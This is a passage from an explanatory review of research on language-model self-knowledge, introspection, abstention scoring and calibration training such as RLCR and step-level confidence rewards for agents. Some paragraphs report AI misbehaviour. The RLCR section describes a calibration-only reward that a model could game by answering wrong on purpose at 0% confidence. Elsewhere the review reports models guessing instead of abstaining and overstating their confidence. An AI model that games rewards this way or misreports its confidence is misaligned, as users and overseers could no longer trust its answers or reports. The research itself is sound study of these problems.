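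The Gemma 3 models, which don't reason before answering, also had an advantage, of 1.7 points (95% interval 0.9 to 2.6). Their advantage can't come from reasoning that the outsider never saw, which might give reasoning models an unfair advantage because they can base an explanation on it.

The other paper, *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), found no such advantage. The researchers looked for odd behaviour in ordinary conversations and edited the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function whose parameters were named "max" and "min". It made the error in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b". They collected many such experiments and trained models to predict whether a given edit would change their own behaviour.

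Training helped considerably, including on prompts from a new source. To test for privileged access, Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on data about themselves and on data about each other. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own.

The two results can both be right, because the outsiders had different evidence. In Mayne and colleagues' experiment, the substitute explanation described why another model had reached the same answer, and its author had never studied the target model. The experiment therefore shows that explanations contain some information specific to the model that wrote them, but an outsider might still be able to learn that information from the model's past behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues let their outsider study that behaviour, and the model then had no advantage over the outsider. They tested only two small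 models, so larger ones might still have an advantage.

Two other studies of self-prediction support the conclusion of Karvonen and colleagues. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models read a record of their past behaviour and predicted how they would behave on new questions. The correlation between prediction and behaviour was 0.19, compared with 0.28 when Claude Sonnet 4 read the same records. Sonnet may have been better at analysing the records, but the models also did no better with their own records than with another model's. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) also found that models had no consistent advantage in predicting themselves, and concluded that a predictor's general ability mattered at least as much as whether it was predicting itself.

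Even if a model does predict its own behaviour better than other models can, the reason may be similarity rather than special access to itself. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts an earlier dispute in which one group found that models trained to predict their own behaviour did better than other models trained on the same task. Another group replied that models are good at predicting any model that resembles them, and that each model resembles itself most. If so, a similar model could assess an agent's work nearly as well as the agent can.

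Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue for a higher standard in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, under which introspection requires both privileged access and a representation *of* an internal state, such as "my answer was a guess". They re-examined two kinds of experiment that had seemed to show introspection.

In one kind of experiment, models learned from examples to predict labels that researchers had computed from the models' activations. Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers could predict the labels equally well from the input words alone. In the other kind, researchers altered a model's activations to insert a concept, then asked the model whether anything had happened. Singh and colleagues added trials in which they left the activations unchanged and wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with the concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported tampering in these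 trials too. Even when the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a separate option, the models couldn't reliably distinguish changes to the prompt from changes to their activations. They seem to have detected that something was unusual without identifying what it was.

Only the requirement of privileged access matters to a user who wants a reliable probability. A simple mechanism that lowered an agent's stated confidence whenever its memory retrieval was weak would be useful even if nothing in the network represented the retrieval as weak. But the experiments by Singh and colleagues show how easily a model can appear to read its internal state when it is responding to the input, which is a warning for confidence research.

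### A test for long runs

None of these experiments used long agent runs. The closest is Suvarna and colleagues' test on terminal tasks, where Tmax-9B, another model of the same size, was as good as Qwen3.5-9B at picking out Qwen's successful attempts. This suggests that a model has no advantage in judging its own attempts, but the test didn't include the reverse comparison on Tmax's attempts, and neither model had been trained for the task.

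A better test would have two agents of similar ability attempt the same tasks several times. Each agent's model would estimate the chance of success for every run by both agents, and Δ would measure the own-model advantage. Either both models should train on the same number of graded runs from each agent, or neither should train. Comparing successful and failed attempts at the same task would remove the effect of task difficulty. Reporting results separately for tasks that only one agent solved would apply the idea behind Ashuach and colleagues' design.

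The outsider would also need the complete record, including the agent's written reasoning. A language model's activations depend only on its weights and the input so far, so a second copy given the same text will reproduce them. Any information an agent has about a run that an outsider lacks must therefore come from its weights or from text the outsider hasn't seen. If a company hides the agent's reasoning from users, the agent may well have an advantage, but only until the outsider is given that reasoning.

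The test should also compare the agent's stated probability, its decision to submit the work or ask for help, and a probe on its activations. If only the probe beat the outsider, the model would have information about its correctness that its stated probability and decisions don't reflect. The agent should report its confidence both in the original conversation and in a fresh one, because the bias towards its own work that Khullar and colleagues found could cancel out a small amount of privileged knowledge.

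Such a test would need many runs. Ashuach and colleagues' gains were around 0.02. By Hanley and McNeil's formula for the standard error of an AUROC, a difference that small reaches two standard errors only after about 2,400 runs. This calculation assumes AUROCs near 0.75, equally many successes and failures, and a correlation of 0.5 between the errors of the two estimates. With 100 runs, the difference would have to be about 0.10 to reach two standard errors.

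## Can training make an agent's own reports calibrated?

After pretraining, developers usually train a model further by rewarding right answers. If a right answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0, guessing can raise the model's score but never lower it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that some guess always has a higher expected score than "I don't know", because whatever the model believes, at least one possible answer has some chance of being right. For example, a random guess at a stranger's birthday is right about one time in 365.

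Kalai and colleagues also examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine graded every answer as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". On one of the nine, SWE-bench, which tests agents on software problems, an agent that submits a broken patch scores the same as one that reports it couldn't fix the bug. Developers use such scores to choose between models, so the incentive to guess extends beyond training.

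OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of this research for general readers, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA. The older o4-mini got 24% of the questions right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined to answer 52%. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, though it made almost three times as many errors. Deducting 0.05 points for each wrong answer would put GPT-5-thinking-mini ahead.

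The argument explains why models answer when they should abstain, but it doesn't fully explain why their stated confidence is too high. A grader that ignores stated confidence gives a right answer the same score at 10% confidence as at 99%. Training with such a grader neither directly rewards high stated confidence nor corrects it.

### A penalty that makes abstaining worthwhile

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses *L* points and an abstention earns 0. If the answer has probability *p* of being right, the expected score for answering is positive when

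$$p - L(1-p) > 0, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{L}{1+L}.$$

A grader can make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of *t* by setting the penalty for a wrong answer to *L* = *t*/(1 − *t*). The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. Giving 1 point for a right answer, *t* points for an abstention and nothing for a wrong answer creates the same incentive.

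The penalty helps only if the model has a good estimate of *p*. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), which uses a rescaled version of the same rule, makes this point. For example, with a threshold of 75%, the agent that attempted 100 tasks would submit its work on the 60 tasks where it states 90% confidence and decline the other 40. Half of the 60 submissions would pass, so it would score 30 − 3 × 30 = −60. Although it followed the rule perfectly, it would score lower than an agent that declined every task and scored 0.

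Strong models can still answer too many questions when they are told how they will be scored. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, gave 4,326 SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and stated the scoring rule in the prompt. The models declined more questions as the confidence threshold rose. But at thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by declining every question, which scores zero.

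The researchers then had each model answer twice and abstain if the answers disagreed. This lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42% in the ordinary test, which would discourage a developer from adopting the procedure. When the prompt stated a penalty of 1 point, a similar procedure raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30.

Smaller models may hardly respond to the threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The prompt told them to abstain if their probability of being right was below the threshold. At a threshold of 75%, they abstained on 20% of questions. Adding a line that restricted the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the abstention rate to 91%. With that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the abstention rate by only 0.8 percentage points.

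These models might have failed to respond to the threshold because they couldn't estimate their chance of being right. To test this, Moon put a probability in the prompt, next to the model's own answer, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. The threshold still made little difference. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, responded better to the supplied probability, but their abstention on ordinary questions rose by only about 3 points. A high abstention rate therefore doesn't show that a model is comparing its chance of being right with the threshold.

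Training can reward a model for abstaining. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), moderate rewards for "I don't know" reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. But a model that only answers or abstains applies one confidence threshold for all users. If it stated a probability, users could set their own thresholds.

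### Rewarding the stated probability

Training can reward the stated probability itself by using the squared error from the Brier score. Let *c* be the stated confidence and *Y* the outcome, 1 for success and 0 for failure. The reward is 1 − (*c* − *Y*)². As with the Brier score itself, the best report is the true probability of success given the model's evidence, *p*, because the expected reward is

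$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[1-(c-Y)^2\bigr] = 1 - p(1-p) - (c-p)^2.$$

Here *p*(1 − *p*) is the variance of *Y*, which the stated confidence can't change. A model with a 40% chance of success earns 0.76 on average if it states 40%, but 0.51 if it states 90%.

Some reasonable-looking alternatives are not proper scoring rules, which means an honest report doesn't always get the highest average reward. With a reward of 1 − |*c* − *Y*|, the same model would get 0.52 on average by stating 40% but 0.60 by stating 0%. Training on absolute error would therefore push every probability below 50% towards 0% and every one above 50% towards 100%.

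Rewarding calibration alone creates another problem, because the model can also influence its chance of success. If it deliberately gives a wrong answer and states 0% confidence, it earns the maximum reward of 1. An honest attempt with a 40% chance of success earns at most 0.76 on average. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) warns that earlier methods that trained only for calibration could encourage such deliberate errors.

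Their own method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), adds a point for a right answer:

$$R = Y - (c-Y)^2.$$

When the stated confidence *c* equals the true probability of being right *p*, the expected reward is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*². An honest attempt with a 40% chance of success now earns 0.16 on average, while a deliberate error earns 0. Since *p*² rises with *p*, the model earns the most by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating that answer's true probability.

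Not every proper scoring rule works in this combination. If the calibration part were the logarithmic score, which is ln *c* after a success and ln(1 − *c*) after a failure, the best expected total at a 40% chance of success would be 0.40 − 0.67 = −0.27. A deliberate error stated with 0% confidence would again score higher. The same holds for any chance of success below about 65%. The squared error avoids this because its penalty never exceeds the point for a right answer, whereas the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit.

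### RLCR on single answers

Damani and colleagues tested RLCR on Qwen2.5-7B, a small pretrained model. They trained it on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions usually require combining facts from two paragraphs. To create uncertainty, they removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. The model wrote its reasoning, its answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and finally a confidence score.

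The table compares RLCR with training that rewarded only correct answers. One row adds a classifier, a second copy of the Qwen model trained on graded answers to predict whether the first model was right. The last three columns are averages over six question sets not used in training.

| | HotpotQA: accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Other sets: accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
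| Ordinary reward | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Ordinary reward, separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

After ordinary training, the model's HotpotQA results are consistent with stating 100% confidence every time. The ECE equals the error rate of 37%, and the AUROC is no better than guessing. RLCR reduced the ECE to 0.03 with almost no loss of accuracy.

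The fall in ECE overstates how much more informative the model's confidence became. RLCR's Brier score on HotpotQA was 0.21, compared with 0.37 for the ordinary model. Stating the average success rate, 62%, for every question would have scored about 0.235, so most of the improvement could have come from learning that average. The AUROC of 0.69 shows that the model also learned something about which answers were right.

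The reward improved calibration more than the written analysis did. When Damani and colleagues told the RLCR model to skip its analysis of uncertainty, its ECE on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Asking the ordinarily trained model to write such an analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. A later method, *RL-ARC* (2026), also uses confidence that the model states during its reasoning.

In mathematics, RLCR reduced ECE from 0.26 to 0.10, but the separate classifier also reached 0.10 and ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.78 compared with 0.67. A version of RLCR that first learned from 500 written examples of uncertainty analysis matched the classifier's AUROC and had a slightly lower ECE. But on other kinds of questions, this version was less accurate than the untrained model, at 43.8% compared with 47.8%.

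On the question sets outside its HotpotQA training, the RLCR-trained model still had an ECE of 0.21, which is about half the untrained model's error but too large for a user to treat its probabilities as accurate. In separate attempts at the same question, the model also sometimes gave incompatible answers whose confidences added up to more than 100%.

### Scoring every step of a run

RLCR grades a confidence stated right after an answer. An agent in the middle of a run may have no answer yet, and it's often unclear whether its latest step was right, because many routes can lead to success. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Ashutosh Hathidara therefore scored the confidence at every step against the final outcome of the run, *Y*. If a run of 30 steps fails, *Y* is 0 for all 30. An agent that stated 50% at each step would receive a calibration reward of 0.75 per step, while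 one that stated 10% would receive 0.99.

Hathidara first trained Qwen2.5-7B on recorded runs by the untrained model in ALFWorld (household tasks), WebShop (an online shop) and TextWorld (text adventures). The trained model read the record up to a given step and produced the next action and a confidence. The table gives the AUROC for predicting the final outcome from a single step.

| | ALFWorld | TextWorld | WebShop |
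|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, untrained | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Stated confidence, trained | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Token probabilities, untrained | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Step position and output length | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.80 |

The training turned nearly useless reports into informative ones, but a formula that used only the step's position in the run and the length of the model's output did better than the trained reports on ALFWorld and TextWorld. Successful runs tend to be shorter, so a step far into a run more often belongs to a failure. After Hathidara removed the effect of position and length, the trained confidence was still informative, with AUROCs of 0.63, 0.68 and 0.81, compared with 0.48 to 0.53 before training.

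An outside score, shown in the token-probability row, also came close to the trained confidence without any training of the agent. This score uses entropy, a measure of how widely the untrained model spread its probability over possible next tokens. It beat the trained confidence on ALFWorld and was within about 0.06 of it on the other two sets.

Six forms of calibration reward gave AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.88 on WebShop, with overlapping error ranges. One used absolute error, which is not a proper scoring rule. The choice of rule could still matter, because AUROC measures only ranking and would not reveal probabilities pushed towards 0 or 100%. The test also contained only about 20 successful steps.

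For a stricter test, Hathidara trained a live agent on its own runs in ALFWorld. In each training round, the agent made six attempts at each of four tasks, and the reward for each attempt depended on how it compared with the other attempts at the same task. Four agents trained with different versions of the calibration reward. A control agent earned a reward for completing tasks and for stating its confidence in the right format, regardless of the confidence level it stated.

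| | Untrained | Control | Calibration rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 20.1% | 18.8% | 18.9% to 20.3% |
| ECE, all steps | 0.419 | 0.429 | 0.053 to 0.115 |
| Brier score, all steps | 0.250 | 0.253 | 0.044 to 0.054 |
| Brier score, first three steps | 0.229 | 0.229 | 0.137 to 0.157 |
| AUROC, first three steps | 0.689 | 0.708 | 0.737 to 0.790 |
| AUROC, first three steps, same task | 0.606 | 0.571 | 0.585 to 0.661 |

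Much of the fall in ECE from 0.42 to below 0.12 came from the agent learning that most runs fail. Its average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. Because failed runs last longer, only about 5% of steps belonged to successful runs. An agent that always reported 5% confidence would have had a Brier score of about 0.05, roughly what the trained agents achieved.

The first three steps are a better test because every run has them, so their position gives almost no clue to whether the run will succeed. On these steps, the trained agents' Brier scores were 0.137 to 0.157, slightly better than the score of about 0.16 that a constant forecast would have received. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest reported confidence, 56% to 66% came from successful runs, up from 49% before training.

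The gain from training came from recognising hard tasks. Hathidara found that training made no clear difference when comparing successful and failed attempts at the same task. The trained agents could separate easy tasks from hard ones to some extent at their first step, before the environment had responded to any action.

TextWorld was a partial exception, where training improved the comparison between attempts at the same task during the first three steps. But the control agent did about as well as the agent with the calibration reward, so the improvement can't be credited to that reward. Live training on WebShop was inconclusive because the agent succeeded in fewer than 2% of its runs.

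Training sometimes teaches a model only its average accuracy. Moon tried to train OLMo 3 7B, one of the open models from the abstention experiment, to state better probabilities. Two of three attempts produced a model that stated 29% for about 99% of its answers. This reduced the Brier score, because the original model had almost always stated very high confidence, but it removed nearly all information about which answers were right. The same method worked better on Qwen2.5-7B, which learned to state 14 different probabilities.

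### Accuracy or consistency?

A model whose confidence does vary may still have learned something other than how often it is right. *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, 2026) investigated this with ten open models, most of them small. The models answered multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic without written reasoning. The researchers measured a model's accuracy on each question as the probability it gave to the right option.

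The researchers first asked each model to state its expected accuracy on a question. These estimates had almost no correlation with the model's actual accuracy (0.04). After the researchers fine-tuned the models to predict their accuracy before answering, the correlation rose to 0.73 on topics held out from the training.

The comparison overstates how much the models' reports improved, because the number before training came from written text, while the number after training came from a probe on the network's activations. A correlation also doesn't establish calibration, since predictions that were all 20 points too high could still have a correlation of 1 with the true values.

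Yax and colleagues compared the predictions with each model's accuracy and with its output consistency, which measures how strongly the model concentrates its probability on one option. For *M* options with probabilities $p_1$ to $p_M$,

$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{-\sum_{j} p_j \ln p_j}{\ln M}.$$

The value is 0 if the model gives every option the same probability and 1 if it always picks the same option.

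A model might answer two four-option questions, each time giving 97% to one option and 1% to each of the others. The 97% option is right on the first question but wrong on the second, where the right option gets 1%.

| | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 97% on the right option | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 97% on a wrong option | 0.01 | 0.88 |

If a model's reported confidence is based on how consistent its answers are, it must be the same for a question the model consistently gets right and one it gets wrong just as consistently. These reports can still be calibrated on average. If the model is right on 80 of 100 such questions, reporting 80% for each is calibrated, even though the model consistently gets 20 of them wrong. On a topic where the model has more false beliefs and is right on only 50 of 100, its answers may be just as consistent. It would then still report 80%, which is 30 points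 too high.

On unfamiliar topics, the trained models' predictions tracked their consistency more closely than their accuracy. When Qwen3.5-9B was trained on some medical topics and predicted its accuracy on others, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with its consistency and 0.81 with its accuracy. It greatly overestimated its accuracy on many questions where it reliably chose a wrong option. Semantic entropy, an external measure of agreement between repeated answers, misses the same errors.

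In arithmetic the pattern was reversed, and the models' predictions correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). The arithmetic test resembled the training much more closely, because its questions fell between the training categories in difficulty. When models trained on arithmetic were tested on science or medicine, their predictions also followed consistency more closely than accuracy. The same happened when models trained on science or medicine were tested on arithmetic, so arithmetic questions alone do not make predictions track accuracy.

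Yax and colleagues found the same pattern for individual questions. The further a question was in meaning from the training material, the more closely the predictions tended to follow consistency. During training, the models learned to track consistency early and accuracy later. When the researchers read the prediction from the middle of the network, it still tracked consistency but largely stopped tracking accuracy.

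The researchers describe consistency tracking as first-person self-knowledge because it draws on a property of the model's own beliefs. They compare accuracy tracking to what an outside observer could learn by watching which topics the model gets right. This distinction helps explain why only consistency tracking carried over to new topics. A model can assess how settled its answer is on any question, but its results in arithmetic are little help in judging how much it knows about eye diseases.

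A model trained to report its confidence can estimate in one pass, before it answers, how consistent its answers would be. This is a practical advantage but not privileged knowledge in the strict sense, because an outsider can measure the same consistency by reading the model's token probabilities or asking the same question many times.

The evidence comes from multiple-choice questions answered without written reasoning. An agent on a long task receives feedback from its tools, which can expose an error it makes consistently. But if it misreads an instruction the same way on every attempt and nothing in the environment contradicts that reading, its confidence could stay high for the same reason.

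### A record of outcomes inside the model

All these training methods need graded outcomes. An outside predictor can learn from the same outcomes, as the separate classifier in the RLCR experiment did, and on mathematics it was about equally well calibrated. RLCR instead adjusts the weights of the model that answers, so the agent states its confidence in its own words. Its calibration still comes largely from an external record of successes and failures, even though the number looks like an internal report.

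Training makes an agent's self-reports more like external scoring, though some differences remain. A trained agent can combine the record of past outcomes with its own activations, which an outside judge may not be able to inspect, so it may make better use of each outcome. The user also needs only one model instead of two. Damani and colleagues suggest that using the same model to answer and to judge confidence is one reason why RLCR did better than the classifier on new kinds of questions.

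But calibration learned in training can become outdated, just as an external score fitted on old tasks can. The ALFWorld agent learned to state low probabilities in an environment where it failed four runs out of five. On much easier tasks, it might keep stating low probabilities and underestimate its chances of success. Further training that made the agent more capable could have the same effect, unless that training also scored its confidence. During RLCR training, the model's confidence must keep adjusting as its accuracy improves, but this adjustment stops when training ends.

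A small change in the prompt can undo what a model has learned. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B to answer or abstain according to thresholds of 50% and 90%. At 75%, a threshold not used in training, the model answered 1% of the questions. Adding the line "Keep your reply to a few words." raised this to at least 93%. The model also answered fewer questions at a threshold of 30% than at 50%, although a lower threshold should never reduce the number of answers. Training one model on four thresholds corrected this, but with the extra line it still answered 93% of the questions.

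Errors in the grading also carry over into the trained agent's reports, because the agent learns to predict whatever *Y* records. Suppose a coding agent trains on automatic tests, and a maintainer would reject a fifth of the patches that pass them because of faults the tests miss. If the agent learns perfectly, 80% of the patches it marks 80% will pass the tests. If that one-fifth rejection rate is the same at every confidence level, and the maintainer also rejects every patch that fails the tests, only 64% of the patches marked 80% will be acceptable. The 80% report would be calibrated for the tests but 16 percentage points too high as a prediction of the maintainer's decision.
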